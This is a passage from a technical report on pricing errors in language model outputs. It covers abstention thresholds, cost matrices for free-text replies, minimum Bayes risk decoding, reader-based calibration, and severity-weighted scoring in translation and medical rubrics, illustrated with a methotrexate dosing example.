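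These results depend on the kind and number of labelled questions used for calibration. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made it too cautious, which did less harm. With OLMo 3 7B at the 75% threshold, the program did worse than always abstaining after calibration on 100 questions and better after calibration on 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little more.

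A trained checker can improve on the model's own estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original's answers were right. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the checker raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the checker also did better than the original estimate, but it scored lower than always abstaining would have.

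### Reading a bad score

An evaluator can find out why a model scores badly under a stated cost by having a program apply the threshold to the model's probabilities. The gap between perfect selection and the program's score measures how poorly those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the program's score and the model's own measures how much the model loses by not following the threshold. In Moon's table, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% reduces the first gap from 0.145 to 0.107 and the second from 0.067 to 0.004. At 75%, the model would therefore have gained very little by following the rule exactly unless its probabilities also improved.

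The diagnosis applies only to the prompt that produced the scores. Without the "I abstain" line, the same 12 models scored roughly 0.06 to 0.27 below always abstaining at 75%, so their decisions lost far more than with it. The share of the shortfall attributed to decisions also depends on the confidence estimate, and a better checker would increase that share. If even a well-calibrated external threshold can't beat always abstaining, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help much, and the system needs better knowledge or a better estimate of when it is right.

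An external threshold suits a service like Gupta's help desk, where the costs are known numbers, the questions come from a steady source and staff can label a few hundred of them. The operator can change the costs without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. An evaluator should score the model and the program together. If the costs never change, training the model for that one penalty may work better. Moon cites earlier research in which models trained this way beat an external threshold at high penalties.

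A general chatbot has no such program around it when a user mentions that a question is about a child's medicine. The user gets whatever the model decides, so the evaluator has to test the model's own decisions, using several sets of costs and several wordings of each set.

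## Why free text has no ready-made cost matrix

A chatbot's reply about a medicine is rarely a class label or a single fact. It is usually several sentences that mix a number with reasons and warnings. A cost matrix relies on four premises, and a reply like this strains all of them:

- The system chooses from a finite list of decisions.
- The true class is fixed before the system decides.
- The cost depends only on the decision and the true class.
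- It is clear who bears the cost.

A bank deciding whether to stop a card payment comes close to meeting all four. For free text, suppose someone with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how much methotrexate to take, and the right dose for them is 10 mg once a week. Taking the weekly dose every day can kill.

### Replies that are partly right

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can write a row of costs for each. But an evaluator only has to assign costs to the replies the system gave. A rule that assigns a cost to any text could replace the table, though such a rule is hard to find.

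The share of true statements in a reply doesn't measure how harmful its errors are. "Take 10 mg of methotrexate every day, with folic acid to reduce side effects" gives the right drug, number of milligrams and supplement, but taking that dose daily could be fatal. "Take 10 mg once a week" is a far better answer, even though it leaves out the folic acid and the regular blood tests that patients need.

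Another option is to assign a cost to each error and add up the costs. Ten possible errors then need only ten costs, instead of one for each of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But adding works only if each error does the same damage whatever else the reply contains. Suppose that leaving out the blood tests costs 5 on its own, and that daily dosing costs 100 if blood tests catch the poisoning early. Without the tests, daily dosing might cost 1,000, not the 105 that adding would give. An extra error can also reduce the damage. If a reply says "every day" at the top and "once a week" further down, the contradiction may prompt the reader to ask somebody.

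The true class is also hard to specify. People whose kidneys work poorly need less methotrexate or none, and the question didn't mention kidneys. A posterior probability could handle that uncertainty, as it does for classifiers. Several right answers are harder to handle, as when one doctor would start the patient on 7.5 mg and another on 15 mg. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) describes the same problem in teaching and peer review, where competent people choose different and sometimes contradictory responses that are all valid. A reader may also use the text to answer a later question, such as what to do after missing a dose, so the fact that matters can depend on a question that comes up after the text is generated.

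### The pharmacist and the patient

Suppose the reply gives the dose as 100 mg. A pharmacist will probably recognise a tenfold overdose and look up the right dose, which takes a minute, but a patient may swallow the 100 mg. The text and the true dose are the same in both cases, so those two things alone can't determine the cost.

Readers can also misunderstand or misuse a correct text. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Working alone, three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who mostly used search engines and health websites. The models had mentioned a relevant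 condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so part of the drop occurred after users had been shown a correct answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better.

Readers with medical training may benefit more from the same kind of help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the training contributed.

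The harm also depends on the reader's circumstances. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first for an unspecified user and then for users with detailed profiles. Identical replies scored about 5 ("safe") for the unspecified user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable ones. Adding personal details to the users' questions, so that the chatbots could adapt their advice, did not close the gap. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts' judgments, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

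If the system knew its reader, each reader could have a separate matrix, just as each card payment can. A general chatbot often doesn't know. Suppose it can give a technical reply, full of abbreviations, or a plain one that stresses "never daily", at these invented costs:

| | Pharmacist reads it | Patient reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reply | 0 | 20 |
| Plain reply | 2 | 1 |

The technical reply has the lower expected cost only if more than 19 in 21 readers, or about 90%, are pharmacists. The table also doesn't show who is harmed by each error. If a pharmacist passes on a wrong dose, the patient is harmed, while the company that runs the chatbot may lose nothing.

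### Sorting replies into a few outcomes

The simplest way to get a finite cost matrix is to sort replies into categories and assign a cost to each, as short-answer tests do with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For the methotrexate question, the categories might be the right dose, an underdose, an overdose and no dose.

People may disagree about which category a reply belongs in. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care, for use in Kenya, South Africa and India. In the Kenyan tests, a chatbot referred a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review rather than to emergency care. The evaluation team scored the reply as one tier too low, but the clinical lead called it a miss. If a reply one tier too low costs 1 and a miss costs 20, this disagreement changes the average cost over 100 cases by 0.19. Laypeople and experts may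 differ even more. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which the two groups agreed only 34% of the time on whether ChatGPT's answers to self-diagnosis questions were correct.

A category's cost is also an average over very different texts. If every wrong dose has the same cost, a system that always errs with 12.5 mg has the same expected cost as one that errs equally often with 100 mg. A single cost for missed frauds likewise ignores the size of the payments. Finer categories, such as a severity scale, would separate these errors but create more boundaries to disagree about.

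Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann's *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) keeps more of the content by converting each reply into a label, a set or another simple structure. For example, a reply to "Which ocean borders the USA?" becomes a set of oceans, and its error is the number of oceans wrongly included or left out. They sample many replies from a model and build the set with the lowest expected error, which contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This set may not match any sample. If three samples list warnings 1 and 2, warnings 2 and 3, and warnings 1 and 3, each warning appears in two of the three samples, so the best set contains all three warnings.

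The threshold of a half applies when an omission and a wrong inclusion are equally bad. If omitting a warning about a drug is nine times as bad as including an unnecessary one, Elkan's formula lowers the threshold to 1/10. Each item becomes a small two-class problem with its own costs. The method handles partly right answers well, but it assumes that the items' costs add up, which the methotrexate errors showed can be false. It also assumes that readers respond the same way to all texts with the same content, so a warning counts equally in the first line and the last.

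### Similarity to a good answer

One can avoid categories by measuring how close a reply is to a good one. *Minimum Bayes risk* decoding, which researchers long used in machine translation, chooses the text with the highest

expected similarity of text *a* = sum over possible true answers *b* of P(*b* given the question) × similarity(*a*, *b*).

This is the general rule of picking the act with the lowest expected loss, where the states are the possible true answers and the loss is 1 minus the similarity. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, trace the approach to Savage.

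Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three answers, A, B and C. B and C have a similarity of 0.8, and A is unlike either.

| Answer | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.53 |

The rule chooses B, although A is the most likely answer, because B is also nearly right if the truth is C. This makes sense if B and C are two versions of the same advice, since the model then gives that advice a total probability of 0.60.

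In practice, nobody can list every possible answer. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) drew 100 translations of each sentence from a model and used them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the unknown true translation. Comparing each candidate with each stand-in takes up to 10,000 comparisons per sentence. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) applies minimum Bayes risk decoding to language models in companies.

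Because the model's own samples stand in for the truth, a mistake that the model makes every time looks like certainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that, when a question has one true answer, the samples' average distance from the truth is at least as large as the lowest expected distance any answer can achieve. If the samples disagree widely, many of them must therefore be far from the truth, but samples that agree may all be right or all be wrong.

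The choice of similarity measure can do more damage. Put doses into the example:

- A is "Take four 2.5 mg tablets once a week".
- B is "Take 100 mg once a week".
- C is "Take 10 mg once a week".

B and C differ by a single character, so a measure based on wording might well give them a similarity of 0.8. The rule then picks B, a tenfold overdose, although the model gives 10 mg a probability of 0.65. B still has the highest score if A is equally similar to both, as long as that similarity is below 0.75. With a measure that compared the doses, A and C would each score 0.65 and B 0.35.

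Common measures have this weakness. Many use an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of these models on phrases such as "2 meters". When picking which of two measurements was closer to a third, the models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best was right 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two of the most popular models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that 13 models averaged 54% accuracy on a test of numerical details, where guessing also gives 50%. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that phrases without numbers, such as "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", can also receive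 high similarity scores.

Amrhein and Sennrich used such a measure, COMET, to choose translations. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. In one case it chose a sentence in which a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. In translations between German and English, one version of COMET led to genuine errors in 7.2% of numbers and a later version in 16.6%. Two older measures that compare strings of characters or words led to errors in 4.4% and 4.6%. Retraining COMET on examples with deliberate mistakes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

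A measure that read doses perfectly would still have a flaw if it were symmetric, with 10 mg as similar to 100 mg as 100 mg is to 10 mg. Suppose the right dose is 10 mg with probability *p* and 100 mg otherwise, and the similarity between the two answers is *s*. The expected similarity of "10 mg" minus that of "100 mg" is

(2*p* − 1)(1 − *s*),

so the rule picks whichever dose is likelier, whatever the value of *s*. If an overdose is nine times as bad as an underdose, the answer with the lowest expected cost is "10 mg" whenever *p* is above 0.1. A symmetric similarity treats the two mistakes as equally bad, as accuracy does. It also assumes that every reader benefits from a text in proportion to how much it resembles a good one, whether the reader is a pharmacist who will spot a wrong number or a patient who won't.

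Wang and Holmes allow the similarity measure to be any function that takes little compute, including a language model's score based on detailed instructions. Such a function could be asymmetric and treat doses correctly. But someone would have to write the costs of the different mistakes into the instructions, a step that using similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Daheim and Gurevych compare each text with a short list of possible states instead of with other texts. They choose the text with the highest

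sum over states of P(state given the context) × utility(text, state).

For methotrexate, the states might be healthy and impaired kidneys. A reply that gives 10 mg a week for healthy kidneys, and tells everyone else not to start until a doctor has set the dose, would do well in both states. No single dose could, so free text has an advantage here over a fixed list of classes. Daheim and Gurevych tested the rule on tutoring and peer-review writing, with teaching strategies and review scores as the states, and found that it can improve the results. They also tried a cautious version that picks the text with the best worst case among the plausible states. It sometimes favoured generic text, which for methotrexate would be something like "Ask your doctor". Someone still has to supply the list of states and a utility for each text in each state.

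### Judging a text by its readers' decisions

Most of the good or harm a text does comes from what people do after reading it, so one can assign costs to their decisions instead. After reading the reply, a patient might take 10 mg, take nothing or ask a pharmacist, and these options fit into an ordinary cost matrix.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. In its set-up, a user asks for a text on some topic, reads it, and later gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. A *reader function* takes the question and the text and returns these probabilities. A language model is *linguistically calibrated* for a given reader if that reader's probabilities are calibrated. The definition applies to any text because calibration is a property of the reader's forecasts, not of the wording.

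An example with invented costs shows why this helps. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a reader 10 and checking the answer first costs 1. Checking is then worthwhile when the answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. If a model always sounds certain and is right 63% of the time, readers who trust it have an average cost of 3.7 per question, compared with 1 if they checked everything. Readers of a calibrated text can check only the doubtful answers, which keeps their average cost at or below 1.

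Following real readers to their decisions and adding up their losses would be slow and expensive. Band and colleagues therefore reward a model when readers give the right answer a high probability, using log loss, a proper scoring rule. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages:

1. They turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph, and the model wrote eight paragraphs for each. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged these into one with statements of confidence, so that an answer in six of the eight might become "75% sure". The small model then learned to write such paragraphs itself.
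2. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model according to the probability that a reader gave to the right answer. The reader at this stage was a pair of small language models, one to list the answers that a paragraph offered and one to attach probabilities to them.

For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning to get its facts right, without stating confidence. They tested the models on new TriviaQA questions, with Claude 2 and then with people as readers:

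| Training | Right (Claude 2 reading) | Calibration error (Claude 2 reading) | Right (people reading) | Calibration error (people reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For factual accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Stage 1 only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Calibration improved greatly with no loss of accuracy, and the improvement partly carried over to new material. On biomedical questions, calibration error was 0.34 after both stages, compared with 0.62 for the model trained for accuracy. On biographies, where the researchers checked each claim separately, it was 0.27, compared with 0.60.

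The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. When Claude 2 was the reader, the researchers counted a text without confidence statements as 100% sure of everything, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Any reasonable expression of doubt would have lowered this error. A model can also get a low calibration error by stating the same confidence every time, but Band and colleagues showed that their model's confidence varied widely and roughly matched its accuracy at each level.

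The readers were also unusual. The researchers told them to ignore what they already knew, which a pharmacist reading about methotrexate would not do. They selected 15 of 117 crowdworkers using two tests of careful, literal reading, and later removed the answers of five who agreed too little with Claude 2. This selection partly explains the close match between people and Claude 2 in the table.

Most of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave less room for interpretation than ordinary hedges. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 a table from an earlier study of how people interpret hedges, in which "likely" means 75%. Suppose a model uses "likely" for answers that are right 75% of the time. A reader who takes the word to mean 75% will check the answer, at a cost of 1. A reader who takes it to mean 95% will act on the answer without checking, at an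 average cost of 2.5. The same text is calibrated for the first reader and overconfident for the second, and a model that doesn't know which reader it has can suit both only by giving numbers.

### Later work on readers

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedging phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single number. Its method collects phrases from a language model, has three other models rate how confident each phrase sounds from 0 to 100, and fits a curve to the ratings. This allows for disagreement between readers, but language models may not disagree in the same way a pharmacist and a patient would.

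Other work calibrates the text directly, without considering readers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) breaks long answers into small claims whose truth is known in advance, and compares the model's confidence in each claim with whether it is right. The calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end, but correcting the probabilities with a standard method largely removed the rise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) decides what to include in an answer using the model's judgement of which reasoning steps are reliable. Relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. These methods can show which claims to trust, but they don't measure whether a reader will notice the claim that matters.

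Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, measured the decisions that readers made from texts. Three experienced investors and three language models read stock market reports, some written by journalists and some by GPT-4o, and picked shares that they expected to rise or fall. For reports published at the close of trading, all three language models were most accurate after reading the journalists' version, at 59% to 66%. All three investors were most accurate after reading one of GPT-4o's versions, at 53% to 75%, compared with 42% to 51% after reading the journalists' reports. A study with three people can't establish a general pattern, but in this one the best text depended on who was reading it.

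Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend language models as standard readers because the models' decisions are easier to reproduce, but the researchers' own results weaken the case for this when the text is meant for people. Their main measure is also the share of correct predictions, so a wrong call counts the same whether the share moves by 1% or 20%.

Bean and colleagues tested simulated readers more directly by repeating their medical experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for real people. The scores of simulated and real patients on this task were unrelated, so the simulation also could not be used to predict which scenarios people would find hard. An evaluator who relied on it would have estimated a failure rate of 39%, when the rate for real people was at least 65%.

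*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a method for evaluating science news, tries to make simulated readers more realistic by grouping the participants in a human study into types and sampling simulated readers in the same proportions. Each simulated reader answers questions before and after reading an article, and the article's score is the improvement. Unlike Band and colleagues' measure, it accounts for what readers already know, so an article that tells pharmacists only familiar facts earns little credit. But it measures knowledge, not decisions, and weights every question equally. A patient who learned how methotrexate works and when doctors first used it, but missed the warning against daily doses, could still score well.

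## Rating the severity of errors in generated text

Tracking what readers decide after reading a text is too expensive for routine testing. Evaluators usually mark the errors in the text instead, assign each one a severity, and add up the weights for those severities. They use the total as a proxy for the cost of the text, and the average total over a test set as a proxy for expected cost. The best-known version of this method comes from translation.

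### Errors in translation

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) is a catalogue of translation errors that grew out of EU research projects in the 2010s. Each user picks the error types they need. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, report that WMT, an annual machine translation competition, has relied on it for human evaluation since 2021. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, drew up a version for news articles, with these main categories:

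- Accuracy covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and text left untranslated.
- Fluency covers punctuation, spelling, grammar and the wrong level of formality.
- Terminology covers terms that are non-standard or inconsistent.
- Style covers awkward wording.
- Locale convention covers the wrong format for dates, names, currencies and the like.

Raters also give each error a severity, which sets its weight:

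| Severity | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | May confuse or mislead the reader, because the meaning changes significantly or the error is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Minor | Noticeable, but without loss of meaning | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) |
| Neutral | A matter of the rater's preference | 0 |

A segment (one or more sentences) too garbled for raters to identify separate errors gets 25 points. In other segments, raters mark at most five errors, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

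Professional translators used the scheme to rate ten translations of each of two sets of news articles, with three raters per segment. People wrote one of the English–German translations by paraphrasing as freely as they could. WMT's original raters, who scored each segment out of 100, ranked this translation last of the ten. Under MQM it ranked third, behind only the other two human translations, probably because raters who have to point to an error cannot lower a text's score just for being unusual.

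Some raters were stricter than others. For Chinese–English, their average totals ranged from 29% below the mean to 26% above it. This hardly affects the ranking, because each rater scored all ten translations of the same documents, but totals read as costs depend partly on how strict the raters were.

### Different weights, different rankings

Suppose a clinic has two translations of a leaflet about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week. Translation A has six minor errors, such as a spelling mistake and an awkward phrase. Translation B's only error is "once a day" in place of "once a week".

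By the news scheme, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so the clinic should print B. Freitag and colleagues had left out MQM's fourth severity, *critical*, because whether an error is disproportionately harmful depends on how people will use the text. Lommel and colleagues keep it for errors that make the whole text unfit for its purpose or risk serious harm, and give 1, 5 and 25 as the default weights for minor, major and critical errors. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), a notice from the European Parliament's translation service, uses 50, 150 and 1,500. The MQM standard had originally recommended 1, 10 and 100. With a minor error set to 1 throughout, the scores are:

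| Scheme | Minor, major, critical | A | B, if major | B, if critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News scheme | 1, 5, none | 6 | 5 | – |
| Default weights | 1, 5, 25 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 1, 3, 30 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Original recommendation | 1, 10, 100 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

Whether B wins depends on whether the scheme has a critical level. If it does not, the result depends on whether a major error counts for more than six minor ones.

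In the published English–German results, the order of two systems depends on the weight given to major errors. eTranslation scored 2.33 points per segment and a system from Tencent scored 2.35, where lower is better. Major errors contributed 1.18 points to eTranslation's score and 1.15 to Tencent's, and minor errors contributed 1.16 and 1.22. Doubling the weight on major errors to 10 gives both systems about 3.52, and a weight of 25 puts Tencent ahead, at 6.97 against 7.06. Most of the ranking is less sensitive to the weight. Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors put the systems in almost the same order as the full score.

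### The length of the text

Translation scores usually divide the penalty by the length of the text. The European Parliament's mark is 100 minus 100 times the penalty per character. One critical error of ordinary type takes the mark to 0 in a sample of 1,500 characters, but leaves it at 90 in a sample of 15,000. Yet an error that leads a patient to take methotrexate every day is just as dangerous in a long leaflet as in a short one. Dividing by length makes sense for judging how careful a translator is, but the cost of a text depends on how many harmful errors a reader meets. Lommel and colleagues note that in many systems a single critical error fails the whole text, which partly solves the problem.

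Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large organisations that buy translations to judge by feel how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages. The limit rose quickly with length at first and then flattened, roughly like a logarithm, so neither the number of errors nor their density alone explained the answers. A limit proportional to length would allow up to 50% more errors in long texts than the managers accepted. One large client would fail a one-page text for one major mistranslation and a seven-page text for three or four. These are a few buyers' views of what is acceptable, so they are weak evidence of how much the errors harm readers.

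### Errors in scanned text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Its standard measure, the *character error rate*, is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. It charges the same for a typo as for a wrong name. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, replace the charge of 1 per edit with a severity between 0 and 1:

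| Level | Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cosmetic, and the reader loses nothing |
| 1 | 0.25 | An obvious error that the context puts right |
| 2 | 0.5 | A possible alternative, which the reader may notice |
| 3 | 0.75 | The reader can tell that something is wrong but cannot recover the original |
| 4 | 1 | Reads perfectly, is false, and gives no sign of it |

An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades outputs, reads the whole line and assigns a probability to each severity level. The severity is the average of the levels' values, weighted by these probabilities. If level 1 has a value of 0.25 and a probability of 60%, and level 2 has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 40%, the severity is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35.

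In one scored line, the correct text has 35 characters and the output needs six edits to match it, so the ordinary error rate is 6/35 = 0.171. One wrong word accounts for three of the edits and most of the total severity. A lower-case "f" and an extra space each have a severity of zero. The six severities add up to 1.90, so the severity-weighted error rate is 1.90/35 = 0.054.

This scale measures whether a reader would notice and repair an error, but the error's expected cost also depends on the damage it does if nobody repairs it. A wrong digit in a dose and a wrong digit in a page number may both be undetectable, and would then both get a severity of 1.

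### Harm classes for medical advice

Medicine has scales that refer to the damage itself. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used four classes from a World Health Organization framework for potential harm: mild, moderate, severe and death. They took 61 published hospital cases and wrote, for each, the next steps that an inexperienced clinician might wrongly propose. Independent clinicians assigned each step to a harm class. The researchers then showed the case and the bad suggestions to language models, 20 times each, and recorded which suggestions the models repeated. The published percentages correspond to these counts of steps that a model repeated at least once:

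| Harm class | Steps suggested | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 53 | 54 | 35 | 23 |
| Moderate | 99 | 87 | 90 | 48 | 34 |
| Severe | 61 | 55 | 50 | 23 | 19 |
| Death | 27 | 21 | 21 | 7 | 3 |

Calculating an expected cost from such a table also requires knowing how often each step comes up. The 21 model versions in the study repeated, on average, 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, but only 5% in more than half of the runs.

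Clinicians may not agree on severity, even when asked a simpler yes-or-no question. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted one error into each of 117 medical answers and asked two reviewers per answer whether the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The 12 reviewers were doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. They said yes in 80.3% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. Two people who each said yes to a random 80.3% of the answers would agree on 0.803² + 0.197² = 68.4%, so the reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. This suggests that most of the inserted errors were serious, but it gives little evidence that the reviewers could tell which ones were.

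### Points for and against

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build it, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, or *rubric*. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum it could earn. The final result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

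An invented rubric for the methotrexate question shows how the points combine. Reply P is thorough but tells the patient to take the drug every day, and reply Q is just "Take 10 mg once a week":

| Criterion | Points | Reply P | Reply Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as once a week | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mentions regular blood tests | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mentions folic acid | +7 | 7 | 0 |
| Asks about kidney problems | +5 | 5 | 0 |
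| Warns about alcohol | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Advises daily doses | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total, out of 35 | | 15 (43%) | 10 (29%) |

A reply containing a fatal instruction can outscore a safer one, because no single error loses more than 10 points and a long reply can make up the loss with enough useful extras. The physicians who write a rubric can guard against this by giving fewer points for extras or by penalising the same error under several criteria, but then the penalty depends on how they divide the rubric into criteria.

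A rubric also has no penalty for errors that its writers did not foresee. Farrow and colleagues took replies by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from HealthBench and two newer tests, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, and had another model insert one clinical error into each. The scores often stayed the same, and in one example a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score. Criteria that check a specific fact caught errors best. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection of those types only, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original replies.

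Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation in their judgements unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the unexplained variation could come from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

### An order is not a cost

A severity scale ranks errors, but an expected cost also depends on how much worse one level is than another. Replacing the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 5, 25 and 125 keeps the ranking but changes the totals. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, takes off 3 points for an error that makes a reply "actively harmful" and 1 point for a slight fault such as an unhelpful tangent. Three tangents therefore count as much as one harmful error, which few people would accept if asked directly.

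*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that rates translation errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings. At level 2 the message is still mostly clear, and at level 3 the error misleads the reader. A sentence with two level-2 errors gets 4 penalty points, and a sentence with one level-3 error gets 3, so the misleading sentence scores better. The competition's guidelines class level 2 as minor and level 3 as major. For news, a minor error has a weight of 1 and a major error a weight of 5, so the penalties become 2 and 5, and the misleading sentence scores worse.

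Averaging over levels has the same problem. In Nguyen and Zang's measure, an edit that the judge considers equally likely to be at level 0 or level 4 gets a severity of 0.5, the same as one it is certain is at level 2. If the five levels had costs of 0, 1, 5, 25 and 125, the first edit would have an expected cost of 62.5 and the second a cost of 5.

Sometimes the order of the severity levels is enough to show which set of errors is worse, without choosing exact weights. Among the harmful steps in the table above, Llama repeated as many potentially fatal ones as GPT-4o (21), fewer severe or worse (71 against 76), fewer moderate or worse (161 against 163) and fewer in all (215 against 216). Llama therefore has the lower total under any weights that rise with severity, because each total is the sum of these four counts, each multiplied by the increase in weight at that level. The same check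 does not settle which of the two leaflets is worse, because B has fewer errors in all but more major ones. Somebody has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as a wrong dose.

Adding up the weights also assumes that the ratio between severities stays constant as errors accumulate, so that if one major error equals five minor ones, twenty major errors equal a hundred minor ones. But a reader may stop noticing minor errors after the tenth, or may lose trust in the whole text and discard it. Lommel and colleagues point out that errors can also trigger one another, so they are not independent.

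### Ways of choosing the weights

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for statistical reasons. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept the one that best combined clear differences between systems with a ranking that stayed stable when they redrew the sample of segments. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used a similar test and found that weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable ranking of the three sets tested. But stability doesn't measure harm. A large weight on a rare error makes totals vary more from sample to sample, so the test tends to favour a low weight for rare errors, even those that could kill someone.

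Lommel and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to asking for a cost. The buyer of a translation states the highest number of minor errors per 1,000 words they would accept, and the highest number of major errors. If the answers are 10 and 2, a major error counts as much as five minor ones. Each question covers only texts with one kind of error, so adding up the weights assumes that a 1,000-word text with five minor errors and one major error is also just acceptable. An evaluator could check this with one more question.

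HealthBench and *PRBench* (2025), a test for law and finance on the same scale from −10 to +10, use points that experts assign directly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes comparing the points with an expert panel's view of which criteria are essential. It also calculates how much of the score a reply keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. In the methotrexate rubric, a reply that omits "once a week" would keep 25 of the 35 points, or 71%, ignoring the penalty for daily doses.

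The choice of weights does not always matter much. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, at least four experienced bankers had to agree on each task's criteria and their weights. Weighting all criteria equally instead moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. But this may only mean that the better models did better on most criteria.

People and language models often find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to assign each a number. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare the criteria of a rubric two at a time. They record the preferred criterion in each pair as α times as important as the other, where α is fixed beforehand, and then find the weights that best fit all the comparisons. They report that scores computed with these weights match human preferences better than scores computed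 with equal weights or with weights that a model assigns directly.

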